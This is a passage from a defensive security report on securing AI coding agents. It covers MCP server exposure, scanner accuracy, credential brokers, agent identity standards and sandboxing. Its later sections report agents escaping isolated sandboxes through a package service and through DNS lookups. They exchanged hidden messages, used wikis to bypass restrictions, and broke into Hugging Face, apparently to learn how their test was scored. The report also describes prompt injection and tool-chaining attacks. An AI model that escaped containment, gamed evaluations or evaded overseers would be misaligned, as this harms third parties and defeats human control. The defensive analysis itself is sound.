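The NSA also objects in its sheet that MCP does not ensure that repeating an operation is harmless. A July change makes this concern more pressing, because under the new version a client whose connection breaks during a request must resend it as a new request with a new number. If the server had already made a payment before the connection broke, it might pay twice unless its developer had added a way to recognise repeats.

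For companies that use MCP anyway, the NSA recommends dividing the system into trust zones by how sensitive the data is. Tools that handle public data can share a zone, while tools for health or financial records need a separate one with explicit access rules. For the bug-fixing agent, this would mean keeping a public documentation server in a different zone from private issues. An outgoing proxy should limit which external addresses the MCP components can reach.

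The NSA also wants servers to check every argument against its schema, its expected range and the situation in which the tool will use it. An issue number can have the right format and still belong to another customer's project. A component should not forward a value if its source is unclear.

For sensitive messages, the NSA recommends digital signatures with an expiry time and protection against replay. Signatures would reveal tampering in transit, but MCP has no standard for them, so the client and server developers would have to agree on an extension. Signatures also would not help against a malicious server, which can sign its own misleading description.

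The recommendations on inventory and scanning need no change to the protocol. A company should keep a list of its agents and tools, with their versions and known flaws. It should also scan its network regularly for servers that are outdated or unapproved, or that don't require a login. Servers can change their network ports, so comparing successive scans helps to find new servers. The sheet gives no figures on how well its recommendations work.

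### How many servers are exposed

Zhou and colleagues searched two databases of internet-connected systems and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 as live remote MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.6%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. But one, meant for a company's internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

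Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some could let an attacker take over an account. The sample included only servers that allowed automatic client registration and that the researchers could test from outside, so the result may not apply to company servers with stricter access.

Padilla's smaller survey from July 2026 confirmed 640 servers and actively tested 414, of which 91.8% had no OAuth. That figure includes servers protected in other ways, so its nearest equivalent in the larger survey is the 69.6% with either a fixed key or no authentication, rather than the 40.6%. The two surveys also used different methods to find servers. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, including some that allowed unauthorized file reads or database queries.

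Public servers also appear and disappear quickly. In Padilla's survey, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm OX examined 15,465 listed servers and found no sign that marketplaces vetted them. Some listings pointed to expired web domains. Anyone who registered one could set up a server there and receive calls from agents still using the old listing.

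### Chains of tools

Tools that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool refuses forbidden commands, but it does not check the contents of a file before running it. An attacker who can use both tools can therefore write a forbidden command to a file and run the file.

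To look for such chains, Zha and colleagues collected the code of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. They used a language model to describe what each tool takes in and what it can affect, then to judge which tools could feed others on the same server. They used ordinary code to discard chains that did not lead from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools.

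These reports are not confirmed flaws. In a sample of 100 servers, the researchers reproduced the effect in 124 of 150 reports, including 19 of 20 chains. The 19 chains came from only nine servers, so they are weak evidence of how common chains are. When the researchers used only the last tool in each of these chains, they could not reproduce any of the effects. A reviewer who checked only that tool could therefore have missed the danger.

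SCAN-MCP also misses real flaws. A version with fewer filters found all 124 confirmed flaws and 44 more, but only 32% of its reports were correct, compared with 83% for the full version. Neither version checks for attack chains that run across two servers, as in the WhatsApp attack.

### How well scanners detect malicious tools

In *MalTool* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues tested whether scanners can recognise deliberately malicious tools. A tool does not automatically see the user's prompt or the agent's trajectory, but one that runs on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to files, which can include the agent's memory, private documents and stored credentials.

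The researchers tested 1,300 malicious tools written from scratch and 5,727 real tools with malicious code added. The tools carried out 13 kinds of harm, such as sending out private files, deleting records or slowing the agent down. To measure false alarms, the researchers used 1,147 repositories of real tools that they took to be harmless. Averaged over the 13 kinds of harm, the scanners performed as follows:

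| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | Real tools with added malicious code missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| All six together | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, while Semgrep and Bandit look for suspicious patterns in code. The other three scanners are meant for agent tools. The last row covers tools flagged by at least one of the six scanners.

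The combination misses few of the altered tools, but it raises so many false alarms that it is little help in choosing servers. If 10 out of 10,000 servers contained hidden malicious code, the combination would, at these rates, flag about nine of them along with some 6,600 harmless servers. Cisco's scanner raises few false alarms and caught at least 80% of the tools that sent data to an outside server, but it missed every tool that planted false records in a database. A malicious tool could corrupt an agent's memory in this way.

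Hu and colleagues had language models write the malicious code, so tools from real attackers may be easier or harder to spot. The real tools in the test all came from MCP marketplaces, so the test does not show how well scanners would work on skills, which agents can also install. A skill is a package of instructions, and often code, for a particular kind of task. One skills site listed more than 934,000 entries within months of opening.

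A company can also run a server before adopting it and check what it returns. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), by Tan, Hao and colleagues, presents a system for this, now named SandScope. It plants distinctive dummy values in environment variables, files and tool arguments, then looks for them in the text that the model would see. If a dummy value appears there, the server could also expose a real password to the model.

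SandScope could complete a basic run for only 35 of 100 repositories. Of these, 33 ran again in a closer test, and 12 of those had dummy values in their output. Some of these cases may be harmless, since a tool can have good reason to repeat its arguments. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety, because SandScope can miss values that a tool has encrypted or compressed, and it avoids tools that appear to write or delete things. Unmodified servers also need a separate sandbox during the test, because SandScope does not isolate them when it runs them.

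### Approving and isolating servers

Since scanners miss so much, a company has to limit which servers its agents can use and what those servers can reach. A list of approved servers is a sensible start. The NSA advises choosing projects that someone still maintains, reviewing their code where possible and offering the approved servers through an internal registry.

The list has to block unapproved installations rather than just advise employees, because agents also install servers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data. Some of these servers have serious flaws that nobody is fixing.

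Pinning a server to a fixed version prevents a new release from reaching the agent without review. But the server also relies on other software packages, which the pin may not cover. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned servers silently pulled in new packages in tests by the security firm Corelight. A company using such a server therefore has to pin those packages too, for example by building the server once and distributing that copy. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to follow the announcements and approve updates promptly.

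For remote servers, the company can at least pin the tool definitions. It stores a fingerprint of each approved tool's name, description and schema, blocks the tool if any of them changes, and has a person review the new version. This would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp attack, but it doesn't detect when an operator changes a tool's code and leaves the definition the same.

A gateway is a good place for these checks because it applies the same rules to every server behind it. Since July 2026, requests to remote servers have had to include the tool's name in a header. A gateway can therefore restrict which tools an agent may call without reading the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Rules about a tool's arguments may still require reading the rest of the message.

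Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the NSA both favour such a layer in front of all servers, but the NSA's sheet describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises care with sensitive data. A gateway also can inspect only the traffic that passes through it, so it would have missed the malware that the fake cryptocurrency servers launched on users' machines.

Running each local server in its own sandbox can limit that kind of damage. The documentation server would have access only to its own files and the few network connections it needs, not to the tracker's token or the agent's memory. If the servers share the user's account, a flaw in the least important one can expose the credentials of all the others.

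Sandboxes would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because one server influenced how the agent used the other. To prevent that, a company can keep unvetted servers out of any session that has access to private data, or use separate agents for unvetted servers and private data and tightly limit what data they exchange. Even then, a compromised server can misuse the credentials it legitimately holds. The GitHub server would have needed a narrower token to keep private repositories out of reach.

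## Credentials and agent identity

A narrower token limits what an agent or a server can reach, but someone still has to decide where to store the token, how long it should work and whose identity it should represent. Most agents use bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them, so the issue tracker cannot distinguish an agent's request from one made with a stolen token.

### Where an agent's credentials sit

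A coding agent usually starts with the credentials already on the developer's computer. They can be in many places:

| Place | Typical contents | How a secret gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | API keys, database passwords | Programs that the agent starts normally inherit them |
| Project files such as .env | API keys, tokens for package registries | The agent opens the file while exploring the code |
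| Files and caches of command-line tools | Cloud keys, Git passwords, login tokens | Any program under the user's account can read them |
| Command-line arguments and shell history | Passwords typed as part of a command | Other programs may see the arguments, and the history keeps a copy |
| Logs and debugging output | Tokens that a program printed | The harness often passes the output to the model |
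| The model's own input | Keys that a user pasted or a tool returned | Conversation history, memory and generated code can all keep copies |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose files that contain credentials. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks still guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which presents a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, .env files and configuration files that any account on the machine could read.

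Letting an ordinary program hold a key is tolerable because its developer decides in advance what the code does with it. An agent, however, can run commands that nobody wrote beforehand. For example, a stranger's bug report could prompt it to print every environment variable, including any keys stored there. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adds that agents start other programs, which the agent's own safeguards do not observe.

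Credentials also leak without an attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on a large marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for signs of credential handling, then ran 3,156 suspicious skills with dummy credentials. After reviewing the results by hand, they found that 520 skills (3.1%) leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 through malice.

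Debugging output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws in the careless group. When a developer prints a token while testing on a laptop, it appears only on the screen. In an agent, the harness captures the same output and adds it to the model's input, where a user's request or a planted instruction can lead the agent to reveal it. The true share of leaky skills may be higher than 3.1%, since Chen and colleagues did not run the skills their initial search passed over.

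The owner of an exposed key has to revoke it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the code does not remove it from other copies. Chen and colleagues found keys in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them from the original repositories.

Configuration files for MCP servers are another common source of leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys in these files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, counted only secrets that its detectors recognise in public files, so the figures are a poor guide to how many keys are in private repositories and on laptops.

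### How a broker acts for the agent

A broker keeps secrets out of an agent's reach, as NVIDIA's red team recommended, by using credentials on the agent's behalf. It takes them from a vault, an encrypted store that the agent cannot open. If the bug-fixing agent wants to answer a public report, the steps are:

1. The agent names an operation, such as "comment on issue 812", and supplies the text. Its request contains no token.
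2. The broker identifies the agent and checks whether the rules allow this operation with these arguments.
3. The broker takes the tracker's token from the vault and attaches it to a request to the tracker.
4. The tracker checks the token and posts the comment.
5. The broker removes any secrets from the reply and returns the result to the agent.

The token never enters the agent's environment, so no command the agent runs can print it. This requires the broker to run outside the agent's sandbox. *Caging the Agents* puts the broker in a separate container beside each agent, where it can also limit the destinations, size and frequency of requests.

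Brokers differ in how much of the request the agent writes. The simplest kind is a proxy that adds a secret to whatever web request the agent writes. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that a compromised agent can use such a proxy to send the secret to an attacker's server.

The remedy is to tie each credential to the addresses that may receive it. *Least privilege for AI agents, a practical setup* (Dodds, 2026) describes how Kody, a commercial product, does this. In Kody, only a person can change a credential's approved addresses. By default, Kody also puts secrets only in a request's headers, because servers often log web addresses, including any secrets in them.

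McKerchar's stricter option is a sealed tool, where the agent chooses the tool and its parameters and the broker writes the whole request. CapSeal likewise gives the agent a narrow action that it cannot pass on, instead of a key. This approach is less flexible because someone has to define a tool for every operation, and the agent cannot try out a service that nobody has prepared. McKerchar sensibly suggests sealing the three to five most sensitive connections first and using ordinary credential proxies for the rest.

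Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, so a proxy between them must decrypt it before adding a secret. For this to work, the agent's environment has to trust a certificate belonging to the proxy. Anthropic offers custom tools as an alternative. With these, the encrypted connection starts outside the agent's environment, so no proxy needs to decrypt it.

### A test of one vault

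In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in Corvic's sandbox and gave it the name of a connection but no secret. One experiment used a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics, and the other a connection to GitHub.

The researchers ran 16 checks and set the expected result of each in advance. Some checks looked for secrets in environment variables, files and outgoing requests. Others called "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a credential to a request for the wrong destination. The researchers also tried to reach the internal addresses where cloud machines get their own credentials.

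All 16 checks gave the expected result. The code made a successful GitHub request without holding the token, and the researchers detected no credential at the echo services. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have passed the leakage checks.

The FRED connection failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but that result is weaker evidence because the experiment never showed the vault logging in successfully. The failure also shows that a connection can still be misconfigured after its key is moved into a vault.

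The study has no comparison group, because the researchers did not run the same checks without the vault. It therefore cannot show how much the vault reduces leakage, and Kenney and colleagues say themselves that 16 chosen checks cannot support an estimate of how common leaks are. Their before-and-after comparison consists of expert ratings, in which they multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

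| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A secret goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a secret in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too much access | 20 | 15 |

The first rating looks optimistic because a vault does not stop users from pasting keys into a chat. It helps only if they use the vault instead, or if another control blocks the pasted text. The last rating is the most useful. A token that can delete a repository can still delete it when stored in a vault.

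Kenney and colleagues did not test a model against planted instructions, nor did they test redirects, stolen renewal tokens or an approved destination that an attacker had taken over. They call a test with an established prompt-injection benchmark the most valuable next step.

### Scope and lifetime

A token's scope and lifetime matter even with a broker, since an attacker might break into the broker or the service behind it.

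Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent has 40 repositories with 25 branches each. A thief copies the agent's token, and the company takes 30 days to notice and revoke it.

| | Permanent token for all repositories | One-hour token for one branch |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the thief can read | 40 | 1 |
| Branches the thief can change | 1,000 | 1 |
| Time available | 720 hours | At most 1 hour |
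| Branches × hours | 720,000 | At most 1 |

The agent needs to read the rest of the code to fix a bug, so the second token gives it read access to the whole repository but write access only to its branch. If a thief steals the token at a random moment in its one-hour lifetime, it will work for another 30 minutes on average.

The ratio of 720,000 to 1 overstates the difference in harm. A thief can copy a repository or insert a malicious line within minutes, and can keep the copied code after the token expires. But the narrow token gives no access to the other 39 repositories, and it expires even if nobody notices the theft.

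Services do not always offer limits this fine. Dodds explains that GitHub's fine-grained tokens can cover chosen repositories and allow either reading or writing, but he mentions no limit by branch. The company could keep the GitHub token in its broker, which would issue the agent a one-hour pass that works only for changes to that branch. Build pipelines have their own tokens, which need similar limits.

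A short token lifetime does not help much if the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent will receive a new token when the old one expires. It also does not help if the attacker has a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. One protection against token theft is to bind a token to a private key that never leaves the agent's machine or the broker. DPoP, an OAuth extension, requires the caller to prove that it holds the key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

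The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they want agents to obtain a credential only when the action requires it.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, a thief used OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to take data from many companies. Drift used these tokens to connect to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records.

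The attack began months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company on an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The thief then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might open further systems. Stolen tokens for another Drift connection also gave access to email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's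 active access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The internet company Cloudflare was one victim. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that the thief obtained 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. Its customers were also at risk because some may have pasted keys into support requests, so Cloudflare told them to treat anything shared that way as compromised.

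In the published accounts, the thief did not need to deceive the chat agent or send it a prompt injection. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or the cloud environment, or why the tokens were there, so it is unclear which control failed first. But the thief could use the tokens from outside Drift's systems, partly through the Tor anonymity network. Tokens bound to a private key would have been useless unless the thief had also stolen the key.

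A broker that serves hundreds of customers holds all their credentials in one place, as Drift did. Keeping secrets away from each agent therefore improves security only if the central store is much harder to break into than the agents were. Separate keys for each customer and a quick way to revoke them all can limit the damage from a break-in.

### Whose identity an agent uses

A token also carries an identity. The bug-fixing agent could act as a maintainer, as a shared service account (an account for programs rather than people), or as a separate principal, which is an identity that can be given its own permissions.

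| The agent acts as | What the tracker records | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer | The maintainer's name | Everything the maintainer can reach |
| A shared service account | The account's name | Everything that any program using the account needs |
| Its own principal, for a maintainer | Both names | Only what the rules allow for both |

An agent that acts as the maintainer is the easiest to set up, but the tracker's records won't show which comments the maintainer wrote. A shared account makes a confused deputy likely, because anyone who can give the agent a task may benefit from permissions the account has for other purposes. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates.

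With a separate principal, the company can limit each run to the permissions that the user, the agent and the task have in common:

A = U ∩ G ∩ T

U is the set of actions the user may take, G is the set the agent may take, and T is the set the task needs. If the maintainer can edit 40 repositories, the agent can edit three of them, and the task concerns one of those three, A covers only that repository.

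Runs that start automatically fit this scheme less well. A stranger whose bug report starts a run has no authority over the code and so cannot delegate any to the agent. The company could give the agent a small set of its own permissions for such runs and name a maintainer who is responsible for them.

### Token exchange and workload identity

OAuth token exchange is a standard way to put both identities into one token. The "subject" is the person for whom the agent acts, and the "actor" is the agent. For a run that a maintainer starts, it works like this:

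1. The maintainer logs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies the maintainer.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a second token.
3. The harness sends both tokens to an authorization server and asks for access to the tracker.
4. The server checks the company's rules and issues a short-lived token for the tracker that names both.
5. The tracker checks the new token before it carries out the request.

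The authorization server and the tracker have to apply the rules, including the overlap between U, G and T, because naming two parties does not itself limit what they can do. A newer extension, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, lets a company's central login service decide which applications an agent may use. MCP uses it for companies that manage access centrally. Ganesan points out that the grant depends on the user's login session and provides no evidence of how well the agent's key is protected.

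In step 2, the agent needs a way to prove its identity without another permanent password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, called workloads. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about the machine and the program, such as which account the program runs under, then issues a short-lived certificate or token. The program can renew it automatically, so nobody has to store a password in a file.

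SPIFFE identifies a program but not its purpose, so an agent that has read a malicious bug report still has the same valid certificate. According to Ganesan, workload identity systems also fit developers' laptops poorly and have no built-in role for a person who approves an action.

### When one agent delegates to another

If the bug-fixing agent asks a second agent to run the tests, the easiest method is to hand over its own token. The second agent then has more access than it needs, and the tracker cannot tell the two apart. A safer system issues a new token under this rule:

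A(child) ⊆ A(parent)

The second agent may do only what the first may do, and preferably far less. Its token should expire no later than the first agent's. For example, if the bug-fixing agent can edit one branch and start test builds until 3 pm, the testing agent might be allowed only to start test builds until 2.30 pm.

The rule fails if the second agent has stronger credentials and uses those instead. Suppose the bug-fixing agent, which may not publish software, asks a release agent to publish a fix. If the release agent checks only its own permissions, it will publish the fix and become a confused deputy. It has to check the authority of each requester, back to the person who started the run.

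The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Revoking an agent's authority should also revoke any authority it passed on.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines several of these ideas. A separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. A person signs a "mandate" that lists the permitted services and actions and sets an expiry time. Any sub-agent's mandate must be narrower. The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model cannot direct a valid signature to another site.

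The design addresses most of the weaknesses in bearer tokens, but Ganesan has not built a full version and argues for its security only informally. His argument also doesn't cover attackers with administrator rights on the developer's computer. Services that support none of the necessary standards would still need ordinary tokens, handled through a broker.

### NIST's concept paper

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) wants to find out how far existing identity standards can solve these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible project. The NCCoE is considering MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, among other standards, and hopes to produce a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratories.

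The paper is a draft for comment and imposes no requirements. Booth and colleagues ask, for example, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to connect an agent's identity with that of the person who approves its work. They also ask whether permissions should change as an agent gains new tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several places. The first phase would cover agents inside companies but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

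The comment period ended on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a 10 November talk that is due to cover NIST's next steps. For now, companies choosing an identity system have to rely on the individual standards and general guidance.

### Misuse of access through a broker

Even a perfect broker would not have stopped the leak from issue 815, in which the bug-fixing agent copied a private issue into a public comment. If the agent had permission both to fetch the private issue and to post the comment, the broker would have attached a valid token to each request. The data would have leaked without anyone stealing a credential.

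McKerchar likewise writes that "a compromised agent doesn't need a secret to abuse an API." A broker can block only the requests its rules forbid, so storing credentials safely does not replace narrow permissions or human approval.

The potential damage grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic reports that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. Even if a credential broker hid every password from the agent, a mistaken command could still take the service down.

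## Sandboxes and network segmentation

A mistaken command can take down a service only if it can reach that service. A company can limit that reach by running the command in a sandbox and by using network segmentation, which divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. Both work below the level of tool calls. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot control the programs it then launches. When the bug-fixing agent runs the project's tests, the policy engine approves one call, even if the tests start a dozen programs that nobody has examined. Those programs must still go through the operating system to open a file or a connection, so a rule enforced there covers them all.

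### Levels of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the kernel the agent's programs share with the host, the machine they run on. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It gives programs access to files, memory and the network, and a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

| Level | What it separates | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
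| Operating-system rules, such as Seatbelt (macOS), AppContainer (Windows) and Bubblewrap (Linux) | The files and connections that a program may use | The kernel, and often the user's account | Hardly any delay, but someone has to write rules that don't break ordinary tools |
| Container, such as Docker | The program's view of files, processes and the network | The kernel, and any folders that someone connects to the container | An image to build and keep up to date |
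| gVisor | Most kernel requests, which go to a second kernel running as an ordinary program | The host's kernel, which handles far fewer requests | Slower file and network operations; some programs do not run |
| MicroVM, Kata container or full virtual machine | The whole kernel | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the hardware | Start-up time and memory, most of all for a full virtual machine |
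| Separate machine | The hardware too | The network, and any service that both machines use | Another machine to buy, patch and administer |

The first two levels leave the host's kernel exposed to whatever runs in the sandbox. This is a bigger risk for a coding agent than for most software, because the agent constantly runs new code, and an attacker who controls some of that code can target a kernel flaw directly. NVIDIA therefore recommends full virtualization. It prefers gVisor to a shared kernel but warns that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's. McKerchar cites the recent Copy.Fail flaw as a reminder of the limits of a shared kernel. He advises companies to run agents in a cloud environment where they can, because it isolates them better than a sandbox on a laptop and takes less work to configure.

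Strong isolation does not make up for loose limits on network and file access. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not require one, while it calls three simpler limits mandatory: no connections to arbitrary sites, no writing outside the project folder, and no changes to the agent's configuration files. A virtual machine with an open internet connection and write access to the user's home folder would break all three.

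### What the sandbox has to enclose

A sandbox needs a separate rule that stops the agent from changing configuration files, because many are in the project folder, where the agent can otherwise write freely. Such a file can name a program that the harness starts automatically, often outside the sandbox. When Forever Security tested planted instruction files, both Codex and Claude Code changed their own settings before taking any harmful action. A sandbox that blocked those changes would have stopped both attacks at that step. NVIDIA wants the block to hold even if the user clicks "approve", so that a person has to edit these files directly.

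For other actions, NVIDIA suggests four tiers of rules:

1. The company forbids access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent reads and writes freely in the project folder, apart from configuration files.
3. The rules allow a few listed exceptions, such as reading one particular key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that single action.

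The harness must not remember a fourth-tier approval. If a user once lets the agent edit a file that runs whenever a terminal opens, an attacker could later use the remembered approval to add a command to that file. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered checks for much the same reason.

Many products sandbox only the commands the agent runs. Hooks (programs that the harness starts at set moments), local MCP servers and scripts inside skills may run outside the sandbox. Such a sandbox would not have confined the malware in the fake cryptocurrency servers. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development program and everything it launches.

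McKerchar found that most harnesses offer a sandbox but leave it off by default. Claude Code's sandbox enforces file and network rules through the kernel, but the user has to enable it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tool calls in a separate Docker container, but the user has to enable this too. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the container is "not a perfect security boundary" but materially limits access to files and processes when the model makes a foolish mistake.

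Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, from May 2026, presents NVIDIA's three mandatory limits to the university's developers as "non-negotiables". This is evidence that interest in the guidance is spreading, but it doesn't show how many developers follow it.

A sandbox that runs for months also becomes less secure, because it accumulates downloaded libraries, cached passwords and code from earlier projects that an intruder could use. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or command, or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

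### Controlling outgoing connections

Egress control matters most when something has already gone wrong. An attacker who runs code in a sandbox usually wants to send data out or to open a connection for giving further commands. Under default-deny, the sandbox has no route to the internet except through a filtering proxy, which handles a request like this:

1. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy for an outside address.
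2. The proxy compares the request with a list of allowed destinations.
3. If the list permits the request, the proxy forwards it. Otherwise it refuses.
4. The proxy records the request either way.

The NSA advises limiting requests by exact web address and access method as well as by site. The bug-fixing agent could then download a library from a public registry but not publish one there. To apply rules this specific to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it, which McKerchar warns can be expensive and cause hard-to-trace faults.

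NVIDIA gives different advice in two documents on how to handle a destination that is not on the allowlist. Its sandboxing guidance favours asking the user, with company-wide blocks that the user cannot override, while its red-team review from September recommends refusing. Asking makes sense when a developer is watching the agent work. The bug-fixing agent starts whenever a stranger files a report, and nobody may be available to answer, so its proxy should refuse.

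The agent must not be able to edit the list of allowed destinations. If the list is in a file in the project folder, a planted instruction can get the agent to add an attacker's site, and the proxy will then forward traffic to it. A firewall inside a container has the same weakness if the agent has administrator rights there. The list should therefore be kept on a separate machine or under an account that the agent cannot use.

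McKerchar concedes that strict allowlists make agents less useful. An agent that does research on the web cannot do much with ten allowed sites, and every new service requires another change to the list. He suggests first recording traffic to learn what is normal, then adding alerts for large uploads and connections to newly registered domains. The bug-fixing agent needs only a few destinations, so its company can start by blocking the rest.

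### How an allowlist can leak

Before a program can connect to a site, it has to look up the site's name to find its numerical address. A network that blocks web connections may still let these lookups out. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in September 2026 after a model reached the internet through a loophole in name lookups. NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to designated, trusted servers. A stricter option is to block the sandbox from looking up outside names and have the proxy do it instead.

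Agents can also leak data through allowed sites that accept uploads. A company may allow a code-sharing site or a wiki because its staff read it, but anyone who can post there can also use it to store data or pass messages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that did this on a public wiki in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July, models from an OpenAI evaluation used public code-snippet sites, among other services, and stored data in someone else's account on another service.

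EchoLeak depended on a similar mistake, since one of Copilot's approved domains would fetch content from anywhere. For each site on the list, someone should check what the agent could write there and who could read it. One obvious risk on the bug-fixing agent's list is the public issue tracker, where the agent posts comments as part of its job.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, in an environment OpenAI called "highly isolated". Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access and was allowed to use the network only to install software packages through a service that OpenAI ran internally. The agents were supposed to work alone. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound.

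OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that both kinds of separation failed, as agents used the package service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. By 19 July, agents also had full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. An alert that day led to an investigation, and OpenAI announced its part in the break-in on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

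METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored their work. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. They did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the break-in, so the public has to rely largely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for that information.

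After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the package service. Agents were misusing the new version by 8 July. The repairs dealt with particular faults, but the service still connected all the sandboxes to one another and had its own access to the internet. A single new flaw could therefore undo the sandboxes' isolation from one another and from the internet.

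Agents are good at finding such flaws because failed attempts take them little effort. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which achieved nothing. A human intruder might have given up much earlier.

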